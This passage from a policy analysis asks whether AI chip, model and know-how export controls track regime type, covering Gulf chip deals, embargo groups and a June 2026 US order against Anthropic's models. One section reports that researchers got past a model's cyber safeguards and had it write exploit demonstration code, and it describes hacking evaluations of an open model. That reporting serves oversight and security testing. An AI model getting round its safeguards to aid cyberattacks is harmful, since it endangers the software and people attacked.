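None of the 18 on the list is an autocracy, so officials might have required democracy as a minimum and then chosen among the democracies by usefulness. Showing that they did would take an autocracy that met the other requirements and was still left out. Singapore comes closest, as a long-standing security partner with a large chip industry. But officials also worried about diversion through Singapore, and they left out Israel, which has elections, a chip industry and close military ties to Washington. So there's no good evidence that officials applied an unstated democracy requirement.

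### How repression can lead to a chip restriction

Regime type is most likely to affect chip sales through Group D:5, which is based on State Department arms embargoes, because some of those embargoes are partly a response to repression. China's dates to the killings in Beijing in 1989. Other embargoes follow wars or United Nations decisions, as with Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

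Nicaragua shows how a government's attack on democracy can lead to chip restrictions. President Daniel Ortega jailed his main challengers before the 2021 election and closed thousands of civic organisations. In March 2024 the State Department restricted arms exports to Nicaragua, and BIS moved the country into Country Group D:5. The two agencies cited repression and human rights abuses, as well as Nicaragua's growing military cooperation with Russia. From then on, licence applications to export AI chips there faced a presumption of denial, although nobody had suggested that Nicaragua was building a large AI industry.

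After Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, BIS moved the country, which was already in D:5, from the ordinary group B to the national security group D:1. This is the clearest case of a regime change leading to a stricter country group. But BIS was responding to this particular coup and the army's violence against protesters, and it had no rule that would have moved other countries after a coup.

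Cambodia left D:5 without becoming more democratic. The State Department had imposed an embargo in December 2021, citing China's growing military presence there, especially at the Ream naval base, as well as corruption and human rights abuses. In 2023 the authorities barred the main opposition party from the election, and Prime Minister Hun Sen then handed power to his son, Hun Manet. V-Dem still classifies Cambodia as an autocracy.

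The State Department nevertheless lifted the embargo in November 2025. It cited Cambodia's pursuit of peace, renewed defence cooperation with the United States and work against transnational crime. Weeks earlier, Hun Manet had signed a peace declaration with Thailand in Trump's presence. In explaining the decision, the department didn't claim that Cambodian elections had become freer.

Chips going to Cambodia still need a licence because the country is also in D:1, but officials no longer have to presume denial. Cambodian companies' data centres in other countries are also free of the headquarters rule.

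Repression therefore helped to put Cambodia on the list, but the government didn't have to end it to get off. If officials had applied a status test, or even a strict conduct test, they would have kept the country in D:5. The case fits an alignment test better, since Cambodia had improved its relations with Washington. It also shows how indirect the list's connection to AI is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed states at more than 20. The diplomats who imposed most of those embargoes were thinking about rifles and aircraft rather than data centres.

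### What Congress would restrict

Members of Congress have mostly described the problem as one of adversaries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November 2026 rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying the best chips were "not for sale to our foremost enemy".

The main chip bills of the current Congress, which sits until January 2027, take a similar approach. None of the bills below defines restricted countries by how they are governed. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud access and let officials decide where to use it. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location after export, whether they go to democracies or autocracies. The GAIN AI Act would put American buyers ahead of customers in "countries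 of concern", which it identifies mainly through arms embargoes, so any influence repression has on D:5 would carry over to the bill.

The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced in December 2025, would make the Commerce Department refuse licences for some chip sales to buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for 30 months. The refusals would cover chips better than those the rules allowed when the bill was introduced. All four countries are autocracies, but the bill lists them by name rather than by regime type, so the refusals would continue for the full 30 months even if Iranians elected a democratic government in the first month.

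## Why did the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia get advanced chips?

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the hardest cases for the claim that American chip controls follow regime type. Both are monarchies that V-Dem classes as closed autocracies. Yet since July 2026 Emirati government agencies have been able to buy the best American AI chips without a licence. Saudi buyers still need one, but the United States has approved tens of thousands of chips for a Saudi state company.

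### From licence requirements to 35,000 chips each

Both countries came under the licence requirement for AI chips in October 2023 because they were in group D:4, the list of countries that raise missile concerns. American officials mostly worried that the chips would help China. Much of that worry concerned G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with reported ties to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

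G42 promised to cut its Chinese ties, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the deal included a binding security framework, which the companies developed in consultation with both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

In May 2025 President Trump toured the Gulf with a group of technology executives, shortly after dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put both countries in its middle tier. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its GB300 Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, according to *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* (2025), by the rights group ADHRB. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, which would be the largest outside the United States. Its core is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt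 cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026).

These agreements left the 2023 licence requirement in place, and approvals came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Each allowance is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre, about a tenth the size of Stargate UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Humain received at least some of its chips in December. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

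The Commerce Department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether the licences restrict what the two companies' customers do with the chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the exports, asked the department to publish the requirements.

### What the July 2026 rule says

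On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the Emirates into A:5, the most favoured country group. It gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*:

- The Emirates has worked with the United States against Iran and its allies for decades, and played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026.
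- Washington named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.
- It is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, a logistics hub, and the source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. (That figure probably counts pledges, since the Emirates had promised $1.4 trillion the year before.)
- It has its own system of export controls, and an American export control officer works there to watch for diversion.

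Joining A:5 would normally free a country's buyers from the chip licence requirement. The bureau instead kept the requirement for the Emirates and wrote a list of approved recipients, called Supplement No. 8. A seller can skip the licence only if the recipient and all end users are on the list, which has three parts:

- **Government agencies.** All of them, including the armed forces, can receive AI chips without a licence. They can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that covers many military and dual-use goods. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify under this heading.
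- **G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42.** They can receive AI chips without a licence but cannot use the wider exception. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries.** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI get both privileges.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the National Security Adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. The bureau said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati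 investment firm, but sales to MGX still need a licence.

The rule contains no human rights condition. When a company wants to join the list, officials consider American national security and foreign policy interests, including how well the company complies with export rules. An official could still raise human rights as a foreign policy interest.

Recipients already on the list no longer need a licence, so they also avoid the human rights review that officials have applied to licence applications since 2020. The exemption for government agencies has no exclusions, so it appears to cover the interior ministry and the police. Strategic Trade Authorization can apply to items on the crime control list, subject to its general restrictions. The Entity List and the end-use rules still apply.

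### China, money and the war with Iran

Supporters of the sales argued that if the United States shut the Emirates out, the Emirates would turn to China. They also said the Emirates had dealt with American concerns. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress in early 2026 that the Emirates had taken "verifiable steps" over its connections to China, according to a report republished by MEXC.

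The first argument depends on what chips China could offer the Gulf instead. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argued in 2025 that China couldn't make enough advanced chips for its own market, let alone export them in large numbers. On this view, Washington could still sell to the Gulf, but it had the leverage to demand more in return.

The economic argument is that the Gulf has cheap energy, a lot of capital and governments that build quickly. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs more computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates before the war, compared with two years in the United States.

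By the time the bureau gave the Emirates its upgrade, the war had made the commercial case weaker than it had been a year earlier. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline when Just Security published its analysis. Just Security calculated that a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance would together push returns in the Emirates below those in the United States.

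The military reason looks stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) opens with the defence partnership and the Iran campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* relays a Wall Street Journal report that described the chips as a reward for Emirati help in the war. But the reward was mostly for past support, as Just Security found no new security commitments from the Emirates and no visible concessions on their relations with China or Russia.

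Andrew Feldman, who runs the American chipmaker Cerebras, welcomed the rule. The Edge Singapore quotes him as saying it was good policy to keep "those who support our values" within the American technology ecosystem. Cerebras has sold heavily to G42, an Emirati company, so he presumably did not count competitive elections among those values.

### What Congress objected to

Most critics in Congress have talked about China and corruption. In May 2025, Democratic senators including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer called the Gulf deals and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis* (2025). Some Republicans were also uneasy, including John Moolenaar of the House China committee, whom The Cipher Brief quotes asking for "verifiable guardrails".

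The corruption charge came later, after the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to pay about half a billion dollars for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Warren and three other senators then proposed a resolution condemning the chip sales. Her floor speech, reproduced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026), covers the payment and the risk that chips would reach China but doesn't mention human rights.

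In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary about the new rule, Warren cited reports that the administration had overruled career staff who warned of diversion to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also objected that the Emirates, unlike every other A:5 country, belongs to none of the multilateral export control arrangements. The rule's table supports this point about the Emirates, which has a mark under A:5 but none under the four columns for those arrangements.

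Trump denied knowing about the investment. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a reply that his assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there are no conflicts of interest. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the rule itself that the investment had influenced it. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the upgrade would strengthen AI security.

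American officials had used conditions in export licences to limit Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres. Just Security objects that these conditions don't apply to a recipient that needs no licence. The November 2026 rule on data centres with large Chinese customers should restore part of the limit, because approval under Supplement No. 8 doesn't override end-use rules.

### Surveillance at home and the war in Sudan

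Human rights groups objected to the Gulf governments' conduct, which Warren had not done. Under Dubai's Oyoon project, thousands of cameras feed video to a command centre that runs face recognition continuously. The rights group ECDHR says in *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance* that the system has led to hundreds of arrests for "suspicious" activities, with no clear explanation of how it identifies them. Gulf governments present such projects as a way to make cities safer and more efficient. They have also published ethical frameworks for AI, but these exempt security uses, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*.

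ADHRB raised similar concerns about Saudi Arabia, where the AI market is largely unregulated. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) raised concerns about Humain's plan to build its own large language model.

This evidence is mostly about systems the governments already had. Dubai launched Oyoon in 2018, well before G42 received any Blackwell chips, so that kind of policing did not require the new chips. The chips could make it cheaper and extend it to reading messages at scale. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they will be used this way, especially as government agencies can now buy them without telling an American licensing officer what they are for.

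The other main objection concerns Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting the army since April 2023. United Nations investigators found "hallmarks of genocide" in the RSF's siege of El Fasher. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 21 senators called the Emirates the RSF's main foreign backer. They cited a Human Rights Watch finding that the Emirates trained hundreds of Colombian mercenaries who fought around El Fasher, and a Reuters report that the Emirates paid for an RSF training camp in Ethiopia.

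Zengerle reported that an Emirati official denied an earlier claim by two American lawmakers that the country was arming the RSF. The Trump administration has accused the RSF of genocide. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November 2025 that something had to be done to cut off the RSF's weapons, and eight months later the administration gave the Emirates its upgrade.

The senators asked the administration to stop certain arms sales to the Emirates, but not chip sales. Warren, who signed their letter, sent her own letter about chips two days later, but it doesn't mention Sudan. Senator Van Hollen's office describes a bill in *Van Hollen, Jacobs Reintroduce Bill to Prohibit US Arms Sales to UAE* that would also ban arms sales until the Emirates stopped supporting the RSF. That condition concerns conduct, and the Emirates could meet it while remaining an absolute monarchy.

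The July rule is connected to the war more directly through drones than through AI. By taking the Emirates out of D:4, the bureau ended special restrictions on supplying goods for Emirati drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. Three months later, Zaidan (2026), in *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi*, blamed the Emirates for its part in Sudan's drone war. A strict conduct test would have given officials reason to keep those restrictions.

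### Why did Saudi Arabia get less?

Until July 2026 the two monarchies' terms were nearly the same. They are now quite different:

| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem category | Closed autocracy | Closed autocracy |
| November 2025 approval | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Defence status | Major Defense Partner | Major non-NATO ally |
| Main country group for chips | A:5 | D:4 |
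| AI chips for government agencies | No licence | Licence |
| AI chips for the national AI company | No licence until April 2027 | Licence |

Saudi Arabia has kept buying under the older system. In October 2026 Humain announced a plan to install about 27,000 more Nvidia processors, with 84 megawatts of capacity. Fifty of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

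Regime type cannot explain why the two countries were treated differently, because it is the same in both. It can't explain the change over time either, since the Emirates went from needing a licence to A:5 in under three years without holding a free national election. Formal defence status explains little, because Trump had announced Saudi Arabia's designation as a major non-NATO ally in November 2025. The Iran war is a better explanation. The bureau credited the Emirates with a key role in it, and Just Security describes the country as a close and vocal supporter. G42's promise to become an American company may also have helped.

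The role of the Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial is harder to assess. Humain got as many chips as G42 in November 2025, months after the investment, which suggests that the investment didn't decide that round. It could still have mattered in July, when only the Emirates moved up. The timing fits both the corruption explanation and the war explanation, and the rule's text doesn't show which is right.

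In 2023 Israel was in D:4, like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but it was exempt from the chip licence requirement because, unlike the two monarchies, it was also in A:6. This could suggest that regime type matters, but A:6 also included Singapore, an electoral autocracy. Israel is still in A:6, so approved Emirati recipients now get better terms than Israeli ones for some military and dual-use goods.

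Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf states, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to ask for similar terms. The rule's criteria are defence ties, investment, and a buyer's ability to keep chips from being diverted. Saudi Arabia could meet all of them without changing how it is governed.

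## Are AI models and know-how restricted by regime type?

The United States has put export controls on AI models twice, with very different results for its allies. The January 2025 control on model weights favoured companies from 18 countries, all democracies. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, treated British citizens the same as Chinese ones. Companies, universities and immigration officials also decide who gets models and know-how, and a few refer openly to authoritarian government.

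### The control on closed weights

The January 2025 control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. It covered those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Training on that scale would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips roughly three months. A developer needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to any country, and the requirement also covered models that foreign developers had trained on American-controlled chips.

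The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) let a company from one of the 18 countries receive the weights without an individual licence if it kept them in a secure facility outside the embargoed states. Companies from everywhere else faced a presumption of denial, which was stricter than the rule's treatment of chips. A Polish bank, for example, could have expected approval for H100s within Poland's allocation but a refusal for a copy of an advanced model.

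No other American AI rule has drawn such a sharp line around a group made up only of democracies. But the rule would have been a poor status test, because it put Poland and Switzerland on the same side of the line as Saudi Arabia and China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the excluded recipients "non-trusted actors", which fits a security or alignment test better.

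The official reasons were also mostly about security. BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI could help with military applications, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance that violates human rights. The human rights conditions for validated companies also covered "repression of democracy", including through censorship, but a customer in a democracy could break these conditions too.

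The rule didn't restrict remote use, so a Saudi company that couldn't get the weights could still send prompts to the model. It also exempted regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 countries from the deemed export requirement. A Chinese citizen employed by an American developer could therefore work with weights that a Polish company couldn't buy.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, were exempt. According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer*, this reflected the government's assessment at the time of their risks and benefits. The exemption also weakened the control on closed models, because the rule didn't cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the best open-weight one. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained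 with 2 × 10²⁶ would not be controlled. Officials presumably saw little point in restricting a closed model when foreigners could download a better one.

No developer had to apply for a licence under this control, because the Trump administration shelved the whole rule two days before companies had to comply. The control was still in the regulations a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. It was removed in November 2026, so nobody knows how officials would have handled a Swiss application.

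### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work on software security.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), this was the first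 export control to target specific AI models.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities.

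Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in it:

- The Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
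- The export regulations let the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground concerns particular countries, but the department applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. The bureau's 2009 opinion on cloud computing left remote use outside the regulations, as did two later opinions in 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner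 a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Four House members, two from each party, asked the department for its evidence and criteria in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capabilities.

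### Allies on the wrong side of the line

Under the export regulations, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a person with refugee status or asylum in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' status, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept using Fable, but a Canadian hospital would have needed a licence.

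Either a status test or an alignment test would have exempted Canada. The department was concerned about security, but it didn't distinguish between friendly and hostile countries. The order left Americans free to use the models, which weakens the possible defence that an online model is hard to close to selected nationalities, because a Chinese hacker can use an American account as well as a British one.

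On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so a Chinese engineer at an American company on the list could use Mythos before the British government could.

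Semafor also reported that American officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. South Korea is a democracy and a US treaty ally, but that didn't exempt its companies from these concerns.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. These conditions applied to the model and its developer, not to the governments of the countries where people would use it. Anthropic was still working with Washington to widen access to Mythos for its international partners.

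Allies noticed how vulnerable they were to losing access. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the shutdown had hindered allies' cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge.

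The bureau could issue a similar order again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that its order rested on an evaluation of the risks and hadn't needed review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the scheme.

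### What anyone can download

Neither the 2025 control nor the 2026 order applied to open-weight models. The voluntary scheme also leaves them out, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. However, Mitchell (2026) reported in August that officials were considering adding them (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can't recall them or control who has them. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. American rules would have little effect on many of the best open models anyway, because Chinese companies now lead in making them.

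The open models are good enough to matter. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and British and American government testers measured its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models managed this on about 20 of the flaws. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.)

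A state that loses access to American models therefore loses a real advantage in cyber work but still has a capable substitute. Running a model of that size takes a lot of hardware, so chip controls can limit the state's use of the substitute even though anyone can download it.

### Whom the companies refuse

AI companies also choose to restrict access by country. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. Chinese groups had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic said it did this because authoritarian states like China can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that such companies would use its models to help hostile militaries, or to train competing models through distillation.

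Part of this reasoning is close to a status test. Democracies also make companies hand over data, but their courts can usually refuse or limit a demand, so the danger Anthropic described depends partly on how a state is governed. The ban itself used a different criterion, the company's list of supported countries, which in 2025 included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, all closed autocracies. That same month Anthropic announced a funding round in which Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part.

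OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also publishes a list of supported countries and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere. In July 2024 it began blocking more traffic from unsupported places, which affected software developers in China. The list gives no reasons for leaving a country out. In 2025 it omitted China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but included the Gulf monarchies. These choices match American sanctions and rivalries better than any democracy index.

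In May 2025 OpenAI launched a programme to help other countries build what it called democratic AI, and the first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI does not seem to have published a rule that depends on whether a country holds free elections.

### Passports and research partners

Much know-how is in people's heads, so governments control it partly through rules about whom a laboratory may hire or teach. The American deemed export rule classifies foreigners by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Iranian-born engineer who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A critic of the Chinese government who has only a Chinese passport counts as Chinese, unless the United States has granted them residency or asylum. The rule uses nationality as a proxy for the risk that someone will take knowledge back to their home country, and does not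 consider the person's own politics.

The June 2026 order briefly gave ordinary employers the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them that an internal tool that automatically sent requests to Fable could give foreign colleagues access even if they had no account.

Visa rules combine nationality and security tests. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's strategy of turning civilian technology to military use. The ban applied only to Chinese nationals, and only to those with these military links. Five years later Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party. This was closer to a political test, though joining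 the party is also a common step in an ordinary career in China.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive technical subjects to get security clearance. It exempts citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and a few other countries. Geopolitical alignment explains this list better than democracy does, since the exemption covers Hungarians and Singaporeans, whose countries V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies, but not Taiwanese or Brazilians.

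Governments differ in how they write research security rules, which set out the collaborations universities should avoid. Canada's 2024 policy denies federal grants for sensitive research, including work on AI, to researchers affiliated with listed institutions. The first list had about 100 institutions, all in China, Russia and Iran, included because of their links to military and security bodies. In the same year, the European Union recommended that its members assess the risks of each project rather than single out countries.

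Britain's Trusted Research guidance, which its security agencies launched in 2019, comes closest to a regime-type test. It advised universities to consider the democratic and ethical values of a prospective partner's country and how these might differ from Britain's. It also advised them to consider whether others could use the research for surveillance and repression, which concerns conduct rather than regime type. The guidance was advisory and had no list of democracies or minimum score, so a university could consider these questions and still sign the agreement.

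### China's limits on its own technology

China also restricts exports of AI technology. In August 2020 its government added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including speech recognition and the personalised recommendation systems behind apps like TikTok. A Chinese company needs a licence to transfer them abroad, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. The requirement applies whether the buyer is in a democracy or an autocracy.

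China's Export Control Law, also passed in 2020, bases controls on national security and national interests. It lets the government retaliate against any country that abuses export controls to harm China. A country's treatment of China can therefore be grounds for restrictions, which is closer to an alignment test than a status test.

Chinese officials have also tried to keep know-how in the country by limiting travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models. Anyone with enough hardware can run one of these models, Kimi K3, including users in the United States and in countries that OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve.

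## What is the case for withholding AI from autocracies?

Hardly any government has made free elections a condition for buying AI, but advocates of strict controls give several reasons why more should. They worry about which states will lead in AI, how rulers will use it on their own people, whether sellers share the blame for that use, and what a buyer that behaves well now might do later. Advocates often combine these reasons, although the reasons justify different rules. For example, a good reason to keep the best chips from China may not justify refusing 5,000 chips to a small monarchy.

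### Who should hold the lead?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped its adversaries would eventually accept the same offer and stop competing.

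He developed the case in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. There he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. A government that controlled them could direct swarms of armed drones, read a whole population's messages, tailor propaganda to each citizen and plan its strategy better than any rival. His argument runs roughly as follows:

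1. Powerful AI could give the leading state a decisive advantage, and the lead could grow because each generation of AI helps to build the next.
2. An autocracy with that advantage could dominate other states and make its own rule almost impossible to end.
3. A democracy with the same advantage would be less likely to do so, because courts, elections and public scrutiny restrain its leaders.
4. Chips and the tools for making them are the main bottleneck, and democracies control most of the supply.
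5. Democracies should therefore withhold them from autocracies.

Support for this view extends beyond the AI companies. Tegmark, a physicist who thinks the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is gaining support in national security circles and that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also uses the term "entente". President Biden shared some of Amodei's concern in his memorandum on AI and authoritarianism, which the Commerce Department quoted in its January 2025 chip rule.

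Amodei also has a commercial interest in export controls, since Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The Decoder mentions critics who accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and others who point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Such interests are a good reason to check his premises, but don't make them false.

The first premise is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Amodei thinks it could be one or two years away but allows that it could take much longer. He expects denying chips to autocracies to slow them by a few years at most, because they will eventually make their own. So the strategy depends on a short critical period in which a temporary lead becomes a lasting one, or at least gives democracies time to build AI more carefully. If autocracies can catch up afterward, a few years' delay is worth much less.

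Amodei qualifies the third premise himself. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, and then by other non-democratic countries with large data centres. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse. AI tools need far fewer people, so an elected leader could also use them to get around the usual checks. Amodei would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda in democracies too. His case depends more on working restraints on power than on elections, so the recent fall in the American score on V-Dem's liberal index complicates it.

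The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. Most autocracies have no company that could build a leading model. Amodei considers them a lesser risk, and his main concern is that a government might seize a large data centre on its territory and use the AI running there. He advises caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal safeguards, but also sees arguments for building some, since they could help democracies compete with China.

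The monarchy's 5,000 chips would hardly matter on this view. Stargate UAE, which could hold about 350,000 GB300s, might.

Regime type is only part of Amodei's reason for refusing China. He singles out China because it combines AI ability, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Neither a democratic China nor a poor dictatorship with no AI industry would fit that description. His reasoning supports a security test, in which officials count the buyer's form of government as part of the threat, rather than a general status test. The entente's offer to other countries is closer to an alignment test, since a friendly monarchy could apparently earn AI's benefits by supporting the coalition even before it held elections.

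### Does AI make repression cheaper?

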